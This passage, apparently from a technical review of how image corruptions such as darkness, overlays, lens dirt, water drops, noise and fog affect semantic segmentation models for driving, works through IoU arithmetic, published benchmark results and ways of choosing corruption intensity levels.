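At level 1, the road loses almost half of its brightness, but the model's score drops by only 4 points. The score collapses at levels 2 and 3, where dark surfaces become almost identical. At level 3, noise with a standard deviation of 5 would reverse 45% of the comparisons between the two shadow surfaces, compared with 8% in the original image. For the road and the kerb, the share would rise from 2% to 13%.

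Cheng and Li describe their noise only as mild, moderate and stronger, so it is unclear from the scores how much of the loss comes from darkness and how much from noise. Running the model on images that are only darkened or only noisy would separate the two effects. The simulation also darkens the whole scene by one rule, while headlights and street lamps at night light some parts and leave others black.

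The results for other models are less reliable. Mask2Former falls only from 64 to 49 at level 3, which would make it far more robust than DeepLabv3+, but its clean score is unusually low. SegFormer scores 66 on clean images, 66 and 67 at the first two low-light levels, and 26 at the third. A copying error seems likely, because the 26 is identical to DeepLabv3+'s score, as are four of SegFormer's eight other scores under low light, motion blur and occlusion.

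If the columns of class scores follow the usual Cityscapes order, DeepLabv3+ can still find the road while missing almost every bus when its average IoU is 26. At level 3, the road still has an IoU of 82 and the sky 70. Pedestrians fall from 78 to 38, traffic signs from 74 to 14, trucks from 79 to 3, riders from 51 to 1, and buses from 88 to 0.

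## Why do artificial overlays often barely matter, and when do they?

An overlay hides some pixels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it covers 2% of the image, it usually lowers the score by about 2% or less, as long as the network still labels the visible pixels correctly. The network often mislabels them when the overlay consists of thousands of small pieces or when water drops bend the light. The harm therefore depends on the overlay's area, edge length, position and transparency. For systems that process video, it also depends on how long the overlay stays in place.

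### The arithmetic of hidden pixels

Suppose an overlay hides a share f of the pixels that a network had labelled correctly for one class, and the network now gets all of them wrong. These pixels move from the true positives to the false negatives. The denominator of IoU stays the same, so

new IoU = (1 − f) · old IoU

An overlay that hides a fraction f of a class lowers a perfect IoU of 1 to 1 − f. Thin lines that hide 2% of every class lower an mIoU of 66% to 64.7%. The dotted lines and zigzags that Lambertenghi and colleagues drew over Virtual KITTI lowered mIoU even less on average.

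The formula leaves out false positives. The network has to give the hidden pixels some label, and a wrong label also counts against the class it names. For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might have 6,000 of road, 3,800 of building and 200 of pedestrian. The network labels every pixel correctly until an overlay covers 200 of them, or 2%.

| Overlay | Label given to hidden pixels | Road IoU | Building IoU | Pedestrian IoU | mIoU |
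|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin lines, spread evenly | Road | 98.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.2% |
| Thin lines, spread evenly | Pedestrian | 98.0% | 98.0% | 50.5% | 82.2% |
| One block over the pedestrian | Road | 96.8% | 100% | 0% | 65.6% |

The overlay has the same area each time, and at least 98% of the labels are correct, but mIoU ranges from 66% to 98%.

The block over the pedestrian would barely change the score in a normal test, because Cityscapes scoring pools all images. Over many images, a randomly placed block hides about the same share of every class, so on average it lowers the score about as much as the lines do. For a driver assistance system, though, a hidden pedestrian is much worse than a few lines across the road.

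### Guessing from the surroundings

Networks often label pixels hidden by an overlay correctly, because the pixels around them usually belong to the same class. Many networks also compute their labels on a coarser grid than the image. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes the BRAVO competition, whose best entry calculated class scores for blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and interpolated between them. A line 2 pixels wide covers only a quarter of such a block.

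*OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) presents patches designed to deceive segmentation networks and compares them with a random patch on Cityscapes images. The random patch measured 200 by 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image. With it, the six networks tested lost between 0.05% and 1.3% of their scores, less than the formula predicts. The patch therefore hardly disturbed the labels around it. If the scores include the pixels under the patch, the networks probably also labelled some of those correctly.

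Large hidden areas are harder to infer from their surroundings because their centres are farther from the visible scene. The middle of a 2-pixel line is one pixel from the visible scene, while the centre of a square covering 25% of a Cityscapes image is 362 pixels away.

Training can improve a network's guesses about what dirt is hiding. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) added generated dirt to Cityscapes images and trained DeepLabv3+ to predict the original labels behind it. On dirty test images, the network scored 38.0, compared with 26.6 for a version trained on clean images. On clean test images, it scored 35.5, compared with 38.1 for the clean-trained version. Uřičář and colleagues warn that the labels behind dirt are less reliable and that the method is prone to overfitting. The network also learns only what is usually behind a patch of mud, such as road, so it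 can't tell whether a child is standing there.

The scoring rule determines whether such guesses affect the score. If hidden pixels keep their original labels, correct guesses raise the score and wrong ones lower it. BRAVO instead scores only valid pixels, which excludes those obscured by, for example, the brightest part of a lens flare. Suppose a rectangle covers 25% of the pixels in every class, and a network gets all the hidden pixels wrong and all the visible ones right. It scores 75% under the first rule and 100% under the second. Reporting both scores would show how much of a loss comes from missing information and how much from mistakes in the visible scene.

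### One large rectangle

Cheng and Li covered part of each Cityscapes image with one randomly placed rectangle. The table compares their mIoU scores with the formula's predictions. It leaves out SegFormer because of the likely copying error in its scores.

| Area covered | DeepLabv3+, predicted | DeepLabv3+, measured | Mask2Former, predicted | Mask2Former, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77 | – | 64 |
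| 8% | 71 | 66 | 59 | 60 |
| 15% | 65 | 58 | 54 | 50 |
| 25% | 58 | 41 | 48 | 35 |

The prediction already counts every hidden pixel as an error, so any further loss must come from false positives or from mistakes in the visible part of the image. At 25%, this further loss is large for both networks.

The class scores for DeepLabv3+ suggest that much of the fall in mIoU comes from rare classes. If the columns follow the usual Cityscapes order, the IoU for trucks fell from 79 to 17 when the rectangle covered 8% of the image. Hiding 8% of the truck pixels should have lowered it only to 73. Trucks and buses together account for more than two fifths of the fall in mIoU at this level, while the other 17 classes kept about 90% of their clean score on average.

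False positives could explain such a collapse. Suppose a class makes up 0.3% of all pixels and the network gives its label to a tenth of the pixels under the rectangles. That adds false positives equal to 0.8% of all pixels, and even a perfect IoU falls to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8) = 27%

The network may also have misread trucks that were only partly visible. The published scores don't distinguish between the two explanations.

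Common classes hold up better. With a quarter of the image covered, the IoU for road is 76, close to the 74 predicted by the formula. The IoU for pedestrians falls from 78 to 50, below the predicted 59.

### Thousands of small squares

The formula fails completely for a corruption called patch drop. In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) divided each video frame into 8-by-8-pixel squares and turned each square black with 10% probability. They tested DeepLabv3+ with a small MobileNet backbone on VIPER, a dataset of labelled driving videos from the game GTA V. They also trained adapters, small additions to the network that use information from earlier frames. The table gives their results in percent.

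| Corruption | mIoU | Correct pixels | Pixels that change class between frames | mIoU with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 90.0 | 7.9 | 41.1 |
| Elastic distortion | 37.7 | 88.8 | 9.0 | 40.3 |
| Frame drop | 36.9 | 82.9 | 20.9 | 40.6 |
| JPEG compression | 10.9 | 31.3 | 21.6 | 33.7 |
| Patch drop | 6.0 | 16.4 | 45.4 | 40.5 |
| Impulse noise | 5.1 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 39.9 |

Frame drop turns whole frames black, also with a probability of 10%. Both corruptions therefore hide a tenth of all pixels, and the formula predicts an mIoU of 36.5 for both. The actual mIoU is 36.9 with frame drop but 6.0 with patch drop. Since the network and the videos are the same, the difference must come from how the black pixels are arranged.

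Under patch drop, most errors are in the visible part of the image. About 90% of the pixels remain visible, but the network labels only 16.4% of all pixels correctly. Even if every correct label is on a visible pixel, more than four fifths of the visible pixels have the wrong label.

Black squares create sharp edges all over the image. On an image the size of those in Cityscapes, patch drop produces about 3,300 black squares with roughly 94,000 pixels of edge. A single square with the same total area has about 1,800. The small squares also leave hardly any region intact. The chance that an area of 40 by 40 pixels, aligned with the grid, contains no black square is

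0.9²⁵ = 7%

With patch drop, the chance that an area of 80 by 80 pixels contains no blacked-out patch is about 0.003%. A network that combines information over such areas therefore almost always has false edges in its input. Impulse noise also spreads false edges across the image, and it does similar harm in the same test. A few lines also have long edges for their area, but they leave large parts of the scene untouched. Elastic distortion blacks out no pixels, so it adds no such edges.

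Edges seem to do less harm when they follow real outlines, since SegFormer lost little accuracy under the Canny edge overlay.

Research on image classifiers supports this explanation. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how blacked-out regions distort the predictions of convolutional networks, which slide their filters over the whole image and cannot skip the missing parts. In an example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces from that paper, ResNet-50 labelled a partly masked picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, apparently because of the mask's pattern.

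A vision transformer divides the image into blocks and can leave some of them out. According to *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), this avoids the bias. But it requires information about which blocks are missing, which a driving system may not have when it receives black squares from its camera. The patch-drop test covers only one small convolutional network, so it's unclear how well SegFormer would do.

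### Water and dirt on the lens

Water drops can hide the scene and show a distorted copy of it. In *Rainy screens*, Porav, Musat and colleagues (2020) displayed Cityscapes images on a monitor and photographed them through a glass pane, first dry and then sprayed with water. This gave them images with real drops and the original labels. DeepLabv3+ scored 79 on the original images, 71 on the photographs through dry glass and 18 on those through wet glass.

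Each drop works like a fisheye lens and shows a larger part of the scene than it covers, so a piece of sky or a tiny building can appear in the middle of the road. When a second network removed the drops from the photographs, the score rose to 63, so the wet images still contained much of the necessary information.

The setup may exaggerate the harm from drops directly on a lens. The pane was 15 cm from the camera and the monitor was 32 cm from it, so many drops were nearly in focus. A car camera focuses on objects metres away, so drops on its lens are much blurrier, with softer edges but spread over a larger area.

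*Learned split-spectrum metalens for obstruction-free broadband imaging in the visible* (Yoon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested how focus changes the effect of real dirt. The researchers photographed printed Cityscapes images through flat experimental lenses, with and without dirt close to the lens. With a conventional design, dirt lowered the mIoU of a large InternImage model from 60.0 to 46.7. With a lens that keeps the distant scene sharp but blurs nearby dirt, the score fell only from 70.8 to 67.0.

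This suggests that blurred dirt does less harm, but the evidence is limited. Yoon and colleagues used only ten images for each condition and left seven of the 19 classes out of the average, including trucks and traffic lights. With the new lens, dirt even raised the IoU for buildings, while the IoU for pavements fell from 63 to 23.

Drivers of test cars can't easily record the same street with a clean lens and a dirty one, so Uřičář and colleagues generated dirt modelled on real soiling. On images from the fisheye cameras that cars use for parking, it lowered DeepLabv3+ from 56.6 to 34.8. A version trained on dirty images scored 48.2. They blend the dirt into the image with a mask m between 0 and 1:

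new pixel = (1 − m) · scene + m · dirt

The mask sets how transparent the dirt is. If the dirt has an even colour and the mask value m is 0.6, the 15-level step at the kerb shrinks to 6 levels. If m is 1, the kerb disappears. The mask also has soft edges, as real dirt does, whereas a black rectangle ends abruptly.

*WoodScape* (2019), which introduced the fisheye images, classifies mud and dust as typically opaque and water and ice as typically transparent, but notes that water often produces opaque regions too.

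Artificial dirt also varies in how it is spread. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a collection of driving images with added dirt, water blur and scratches, divides each image into a 10 by 10 grid and places patches of dirt within the cells. This leaves fewer large areas untouched than a single rectangle does, so results for one are weak evidence about the other.

### Position and persistence

Dirt on a real lens stays in one part of the image, unlike a rectangle placed at a new random position in each test image. Mud at the bottom of the lens mostly hides road, but at the height of the horizon it can repeatedly hide distant pedestrians and traffic lights. Random positions average out this difference. Leonhard and colleagues have added an option to PerturbationDrive that places distortions on the regions a network relies on most, or on random regions for comparison. Parking cameras are more exposed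 to dirt than a front camera, which sits behind the windscreen.

How long an overlay stays in place makes no difference to a network that processes each frame separately. It does matter to a system that remembers earlier frames, such as the one with adapters. In their simplest form, these adapters mix each new feature value z with the stored value from the frame before:

new stored value = β · z + (1 − β) · old stored value

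Here β lies between 0 and 1, and a small β gives more weight to the past. Patch drop chooses new squares for every frame, so the chance that the same square is black three times in a row is 0.1%. Earlier frames almost always contain the missing information, and the adapters raised mIoU from 6.0 to 40.5. Dutson and colleagues trained the adapters on patch drop, so the result doesn't show how the adapters would handle an unfamiliar overlay.

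Dried mud covers the same part of the lens in every frame, so memory helps only if the hidden object was visible elsewhere in the image a moment earlier and the system can follow its movement. Water drops stay for several frames and then slide away, which PerturbationDrive can now simulate with drops that drift across the image. A test that draws new splatter for every frame would make a partly blocked lens look easier to handle than it is for a system with memory.

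## How should intensity levels be chosen?

An intensity level is only a label for a parameter setting, and the choice of settings can decide which of two corruptions ranks as worse. Suppose a model scores 0.66 on clean images and has the following mIoU under two invented corruptions:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean, levels 1–2 | Mean, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
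| A | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

A is worse than B over all five levels and at level 3 alone, but B is worse over levels 1 and 2. B is also slightly worse when levels 1 to 3 are averaged (0.55 against 0.56).

In real results, too, which corruption is more harmful can depend on the intensity level. In the Virtual KITTI test by Lambertenghi and colleagues, the mIoU at the least harmful level was 0.64 for Gaussian noise and 0.58 for Poisson noise. At the most harmful level, it was 0.23 for Gaussian noise and 0.32 for Poisson noise. Gaussian noise has the lower mean mIoU, but Poisson noise could be the bigger problem for a camera that only produces mild noise.

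### Levels inherited from ImageNet-C

Most segmentation studies reuse the five severity levels that Hendrycks and Dietterich chose for ImageNet-C. Shared levels make results comparable and stop researchers from picking the ones that suit their own model. But the same level is harder for some corruptions than for others, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by AlexNet's.

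The settings also differ widely in how much they change the image. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured this with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the distorted image with the original pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀( 255² / mean squared error )

A lower PSNR means a larger change to the image. On ImageNet images, JPEG compression has a PSNR of 29.0 at level 1 and 24.7 at level 5, while fog has a PSNR of 14.4 even at level 1. The typical error is therefore about 15 grey levels for the strongest JPEG compression and 49 for the mildest fog.

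The same setting can also produce a stronger or weaker corruption on another dataset. The table shows the signal-to-noise ratios that Kamann and Rother measured at each level for two kinds of noise. A lower ratio means stronger noise.

| Level | Gaussian, Cityscapes | Gaussian, PASCAL VOC | Speckle, Cityscapes | Speckle, PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 15.5 | 14.5 | 17.1 |
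| 3 | 6.8 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 9.2 |

At level 1, the mildest setting, Gaussian noise is 5.4 decibels stronger on Cityscapes than on PASCAL VOC, a factor of about 3.5 in power. That makes it nearly as strong as level 3 on PASCAL VOC. The difference is probably because Cityscapes images are darker, so the same noise is stronger relative to the signal. The smaller gap for speckle noise fits this explanation, because speckle noise weakens in dark areas.

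The steps between levels are uneven too. On Cityscapes, the ratio for speckle noise falls by 4.7 decibels from level 2 to level 3 but by only 1.9 from level 3 to level 4.

Researchers have left out some of the strong settings. Kamann and Rother averaged noise over levels 1 to 3 but JPEG compression over levels 1 to 5, which affects their ranking of corruptions. Xception-71 scores 41.2 under speckle noise and 40.2 under JPEG compression, so JPEG compression ranks as slightly worse. Including levels 4 and 5 for speckle noise would reverse that order if its score at those two levels averaged less than 38.7, which is almost certain given how much stronger the noise is there.

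Agnihotri and colleagues used only level 3, arguing that level 1 is too weak and level 5 too strong. They credit this finding to Michaelis and colleagues. Testing at a single middle level limits the computation needed for a large comparison and avoids scores near the minimum, but it can't show where two performance curves cross or where a model's performance starts to fall sharply.

Blur has a further problem, because the code defines its size in pixels. Defocus blur at level 5 spreads each point over a disc about 20 pixels wide. That is 9% of the width of a standard ImageNet image (224 pixels) but only 1% of the width of a Cityscapes image (2,048 pixels). Michaelis and colleagues adapted the functions to run on images of any size, but the blur radius is still fixed in pixels.

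Scaling blur to the width of the image can make the effect of an intensity level less consistent across datasets. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, tested detectors that look for missing people in drone images and scaled all pixel-based settings to the longer side of the image. At their highest level, the motion blur was 100 pixels long on images 4,000 pixels wide and 16 pixels long on images 640 pixels wide. Most people in both datasets covered between 32 × 32 and 96 × 96 pixels, so the same level smeared a person by more than their own width in the larger images but by only a fraction of it in the smaller ones.

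What matters is the size of the objects. In *CrowdCC*, a benchmark for counting people in crowds, Hasan and Peng (2026) scaled motion blur to the median distance between neighbouring heads in each image. A driving test could use the height of a pedestrian at a fixed distance:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels · height in metres / distance in metres

In images from a camera with a focal length of 2,200 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 75 pixels high at 50 metres and 37 pixels high at 100 metres. A developer could define a level as a blur one fifth of the pedestrian's height at 50 metres, which is 15 pixels for this camera, and recalculate the pixel length for any other camera.

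### Raising the strength until people cannot read the scene

Lambertenghi and colleagues set their own levels by eye. They strengthened each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene, took the last legible setting as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps. For the 2026 version of the software, three assessors did this independently, and their agreement determined the limit. Leonhard and colleagues also made the criterion more specific by counting a scene as illegible once a person can no longer confidently infer the right driving action from it.

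Every corruption at its highest level leaves the image just about legible to a person, so a low score there shows that the model fails on images people can still make out. A low score at the highest level of ImageNet-C doesn't show this. On Virtual KITTI, the lowest score was 0.21 for impulse noise and 0.65 for contrast, and comparing these is fairer than comparing scores at two arbitrary settings.

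The method has two weaknesses, though. An assessor who watches an image degrade step by step already knows what it shows and will probably recognise it at higher intensities than someone seeing it for the first time, which raises the maximum. The criterion also applies to the whole scene, and a street can remain recognisable long after a distant pedestrian is no longer visible.

Equal steps in a setting rarely produce equal steps in effect. When the kerb is 15 grey levels brighter than the road, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 grey levels makes the road look brighter than the kerb in 30%, 40%, 43%, 45% or 46% of neighbouring pixel pairs, respectively. The mildest level adds 30 percentage points of reversals, and the other four together add only 16. Fog in the Virtual KITTI test behaved in the opposite way, with most of its damage at a single level.

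Legibility is also unrelated to how often a distortion occurs. People can read a scene through very strong noise, so the noise levels extend far beyond what a working camera produces in daylight. The hand-set snow levels may instead have been mild, which would fit snow's small effect on Virtual KITTI.

For effects that move across a video, such as rain, smoke or glare, Leonhard and colleagues set the levels by opacity instead of a legibility limit, from 20% at the mildest to 100% at the strongest. A few fully opaque raindrops may hide much less of the road than half-transparent smoke, so here too, equal levels do not mean that the road is equally visible.

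### Thresholds from human experiments

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) replaced the judgement of a few researchers with an experiment on about 2,000 people. They require that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it does not affect the model's either. To apply this requirement, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed and a rule for deciding when people start to make more mistakes.

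The measure, called visual change (Δv), is based on two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite if people cannot see the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) uses the statistics of natural scenes to estimate how much of the original image's information survives. It is 1 for a perfect copy, lower for a degraded image, and above 1 if the change improves the image.

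Δv = 0, if VSNR is infinite or VIF is above 1

Δv = 1 − VIF, otherwise

An image with a VIF of 0.3 thus has a visual change (Δv) of 0.7. Δv is more useful than a raw intensity setting because it depends on the image. The same increase in brightness can make a car easier to see in a dark photograph but make it disappear in a pale one.

Hu and colleagues then created 1,000 pairs of original and distorted ImageNet photographs for each of eight transformations. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that interrupted further processing in the brain. They then chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged each image. No one saw two versions of the same photograph, so no one could rely on remembering the original.

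To find the threshold, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δv, divided the scale from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, and smoothed the results. In each interval, they compared people's accuracy with their accuracy m₀ on the originals, using a one-sided binomial test. If people gave n answers in an interval and x of them were correct, the test calculates how likely such a poor result would be if the distortion made no difference:

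p = sum over i from 0 to x of C(n, i) · m₀^i · (1 − m₀)^(n − i)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. Suppose people are right 95% of the time on the originals and give 100 answers in one interval. If 91 are correct, p is 6.3%, which could easily be chance. If 90 are correct, p is 2.8%, below the usual limit of 5%, so the drop counts as significant. The tolerated range ends where accuracy first drops significantly. (The printed rule has the inequality the other way round, which looks like a slip, because it would end the range almost immediately.)

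The researchers also calculated a threshold that doesn't require correct labels, based on whether people gave the same answer for the distorted image as for the original. The table shows both thresholds for ImageNet and the accuracy threshold for CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs.

| Transformation | Accuracy, ImageNet | Same answer, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – |
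| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Change of colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – |

For contrast corruption, people's answers began to change at 0.28, but their accuracy held until 0.77. This is possible because some answers change from wrong to right while others change from right to wrong.

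People tolerated a visual change (Δv) of 0.98 from defocus blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter. Even for people, then, the same Δv isn't equally difficult across corruptions, so each corruption needs its own threshold. The thresholds also don't carry over to other kinds of images, where the one for JPEG compression dropped from 0.94 to 0.60. Within one dataset, the thresholds seem stable, since the curves did not differ noticeably when Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis on random subsets with 60% of the images.

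The result of the significance test also depends on the number of answers. With 100 answers per interval, accuracy has to fall from 95% to 90% before the drop is significant, but with 1,000 answers a fall to just under 94% is enough. A larger experiment can therefore produce a lower threshold than a smaller one, even if people see equally well in both. It would be better to decide beforehand how large a drop matters, such as two percentage points.

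The check on the model is also stricter than it sounds. A model passes only if its loss of accuracy within the tolerated range is zero or less with 95% confidence:

loss + 1.645 · standard deviation of the loss ≤ 0

For ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the measured loss was 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061, so the left side is 0.0145 and the model fails. Even a model with no measured loss would fail, because the left side would still be 0.0100. A usable version of the test for segmentation would allow a small margin.

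Hu and colleagues say their requirements also apply to segmentation, with IoU in place of accuracy, but they tested only the recognition of cars in photographs. Spotting a car that fills much of a picture is easier than finding a pedestrian 80 metres away, so thresholds from their experiment would be too generous for a driving camera. VIF is also meant for changes that weaken the image locally or add noise, so it suits blur and noise much better than black rectangles or elastic distortion.

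The experiment is practical to run. Each transformation needed 5,000 answers on distorted images, or about 17 minutes of total viewing time. For driving, participants could look briefly at part of a street image and say whether a pedestrian is standing at a marked spot.

### Matching image statistics

It takes less work to choose settings at which a program measures the same amount of distortion for every corruption. Zhang and colleagues did this for six corruptions that imitate faulty sensors, using PSNR and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Using 500 images per dataset, they aimed for a PSNR near 25 at level 1 and between 12 and 14 at level 5. They fixed the settings before testing any model, so they could not adjust the levels to produce a particular result.

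Corruptions with similar statistics still had different effects on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which classify an image by first scoring named concepts in it. At level 5, Gaussian noise had a PSNR of 13.4 and reduced one model's accuracy from 70% on clean images to 5%. One large black patch changed the pixels more, with a PSNR of 11.8, but reduced accuracy only to 47%. The patch covers 30% of the image and leaves the rest unchanged.

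SSIM fits this pair better, at 0.17 for the noise and 0.67 for the patch, but it fails for another pair. Salt-and-pepper noise, a form of impulse noise, had a lower PSNR (11.4) and SSIM (0.14) than Gaussian noise, yet Gaussian noise did the most harm to all three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that intensity levels allow comparisons within one corruption, but that the same level does not mean equal difficulty across corruptions.

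Segmentation results show a similar mismatch between pixel change and accuracy loss. Fog changes pixel values much more than JPEG compression does on ImageNet, but SegFormer-B5 loses much less accuracy to fog than to JPEG compression on Cityscapes-C.

Vinaykumar and Kamasani's artificial smoke and dust both reduce contrast, and at the highest level the remaining contrast was an even closer match, at 0.0475 and 0.0489. The detector YOLOv11 still found 39% of the people in one dataset through the smoke but only 6% through the dust. The dust is brown and contains coarse grain, as if some of it were close to the lens. Grain adds false detail, which would explain the difference, but the researchers did not test it separately.

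They use image statistics only to check that each level is stronger than the one before. Every corruption has a declared statistic, such as mean brightness for low light or edge strength for motion blur, and a program checks that its average over 20 fixed images moves in the right direction as the level rises. This would catch a corruption whose levels barely differ. The check covers only the average, so the order can still be wrong for a single image. It also failed for rain, because the streaks raise edge strength while the accompanying blur lowers it.

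A developer could try to make the corruptions equally difficult by choosing intensity levels at which a reference model loses the same accuracy under each one. All corruptions would then tie for that model, so ranking them for it would be meaningless. The levels would be useful only for comparing other models with the reference.

### Physical units

Settings in physical units tell a developer what conditions a result applies to. Fog is the clearest case. Light from an object fades with distance, and the contrast that remains at distance d is

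contrast remaining = e^(−β · d)

The attenuation coefficient β describes how dense the fog is. By convention, visibility ends where 5% of the contrast remains, so

visibility = ln(20) / β ≈ 3 / β

Foggy Cityscapes is a version of Cityscapes with simulated fog. It has three fog levels defined by this coefficient, and Michaelis and colleagues list them. The other columns follow from the formulas.

| β per metre | Visibility | Contrast remaining at 50 m |
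|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 m | 78% |
| 0.01 | 300 m | 61% |
| 0.02 | 150 m | 37% |

At 50 metres, the kerb's 15 grey levels shrink to about 12, 9 and 6. ImageNet-C fog can't be interpreted this way, because it lays a random cloud pattern over the image regardless of distance.

Darkness is most naturally measured in stops, each of which halves the light. Vinaykumar and Kamasani multiplied the light by 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045, a loss of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, and added noise that grows relative to the image as the light falls. They compare the darkest level to a dim exposure at dusk. At that level, all three of their detectors missed every person in both datasets. In 300 real drone images taken at night, only 2 of 759 people were detected. The real images don't prove that the simulation is accurate, but they indicate that an unrealistic setting isn't the only reason the detectors failed.

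Motion blur depends on the exposure time and the camera's movement. Suppose a camera has 2,048 pixels across a 50-degree field of view, or about 41 pixels per degree. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the image shifts by 0.2 degrees, or 8 pixels. A developer who knows the longest exposure time and the fastest turn can calculate the strongest blur that turning will cause.

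For lens blur, a developer can set intensity levels from lens design data, as Kamann and Rother did for their realistic lens blur. That blur did far less harm than defocus blur, so the standard defocus settings would greatly overstate the effect of an ordinary lens.

Physical units do not make corruptions equally hard, either. The smoke and dust in *AegisBench* also had nearly the same optical depth (1.39 and 1.43), a measure of how much light the haze removes. Some corruptions, such as zigzag lines or phase scrambling, have no physical unit at all. A realistic setting also does not indicate how often the condition occurs. Vinaykumar and Kamasani chose their levels to range from mild to severe and did not fit them to measurements from real disasters.

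Hasan and Peng define intensity levels by physical or technical settings where these exist, such as the exposure for low light and the compression setting for video. They match the contrast and colour saturation of artificial rain, and the brightness and saturation of artificial snow, to the ranges in real photographs. Finally, they review the distorted images to check that some evidence of every labelled head is still visible.

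With levels chosen this way, blur on distant parts of the scene raised the counting error most, by 99% on average over 26 models. Overexposed highlights raised it by 86%, haze by 84% and Gaussian noise by 82%. In segmentation tests with inherited levels, noise usually does the most harm. The ranking may differ here because of the task rather than the calibration. Still, a blur scaled to the size of the heads was much more likely to do harm than one with a fixed radius.

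### Raising the strength until the system fails

A test can report the strength at which the model first fails instead of averaging over levels. Leonhard and colleagues' software can do this in a driving simulator. It starts each corruption at a low level and raises it until the driving system fails or no levels are left, then moves on to the next corruption. On stored images, it runs all levels.

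For segmentation, the failure point is the lowest level at which the score falls below a chosen limit L:

failure point of c = smallest s with M(c, s) < L

Test results are easy to use if the intensity levels have physical units. For example, an engineer who knows that the score falls below 0.50 once visibility drops under 150 metres can decide when to switch the system off. They can't work this out from an average over five levels.

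However, the choice of limit can change the ranking. With a limit of 0.50, corruption A from the invented example fails at level 3 and B at level 4, so A is worse. With a limit of 0.59, A still fails at level 3 but B fails at level 1. The limit therefore has to come from the needs of the driving function, not from the test results.

Stopping at the first failure also assumes that more distortion always does more harm. This can be false for brightness, because making a dark image somewhat brighter may help before further brightening hurts. Random corruptions such as noise or splatter can cause a failure by chance at a low level, so testers should repeat each level with different random patterns before recording a failure point.

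### A procedure for choosing levels

No single method is enough, but they complement one another. The following steps use fog as an example.

1. Define the operating range. Hu and colleagues started from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of what can go wrong in computer vision, and kept 954 of its 1,470 entries as relevant to image changes. A developer can use such a list to select corruptions, then take the range of each from camera data and weather records. If a car may drive itself in visibility down to 100 metres, suitable levels are 1,000, 500, 300, 200 and 100 metres. At a distance of 50 metres, they leave 86%, 74%, 61%, 47% and 22% of the contrast.

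2. Set a legibility limit. People who have not seen the clean images should judge the distorted ones, and they should look for particular objects as well as judge the whole scene. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a pedestrian 80 metres away keeps only 9% of their contrast. If people can't find the pedestrian either, the developer should report those pixels separately, because a wrong label there is not evidence of a fragile model. Levels beyond the limit can stay in the test if the car may really encounter them.

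3. Scale the settings to the resolution. Blur should have a fixed size relative to objects that matter, such as a pedestrian at 50 metres. The program should apply the corruption at the camera's full resolution, before the model shrinks the image, because shrinking averages out part of the noise.

4. Check that damage rises with level. An image statistic should confirm that each level changes the images more than the one before, and the model's score should then fall or stay level. If the score stays flat, as it did for white balance on Virtual KITTI, the statistic helps to tell a robust model from settings that hardly changed the images. If the score rises, either the corruption helps the model or the code has an error.

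5. Publish the parameters and the full curves. Readers need the setting in its original unit, the image size, the random seeds, and the score at every level. They can then calculate an average that fits their own conditions. Suppose a camera spends 60% of its time under a corruption at level 1, 25% at level 2, 10% at level 3, 4% at level 4 and 1% at level 5. With these weights, corruption A from the invented example scores 0.59 and B scores 0.56, so B does more harm on average, although A is far worse at level 5.

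## Do artificial corruptions predict performance in real bad weather?

Scores on corrupted images predict fairly well which of two very different models will do better in real bad weather, but they are a poor guide to how much accuracy either model will lose. The scores also match real performance much less closely in fog and at night than in snow.

### Ranking models on artificial and real images

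Agnihotri and colleagues tested this directly. They took segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, from U-Net, a convolutional design from 2015, to InternImage from 2023. They scored each model on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions at level 3, and again on ACDC's real images of fog, rain, snow and night. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

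r = sum of (x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √( sum of (x − mean x)² · sum of (y − mean y)² )

Here x is a model's mIoU on corrupted images, y is its mIoU on real ones, and the sums run over the models. An r of 1 means that all models lie on a rising straight line, and an r of 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

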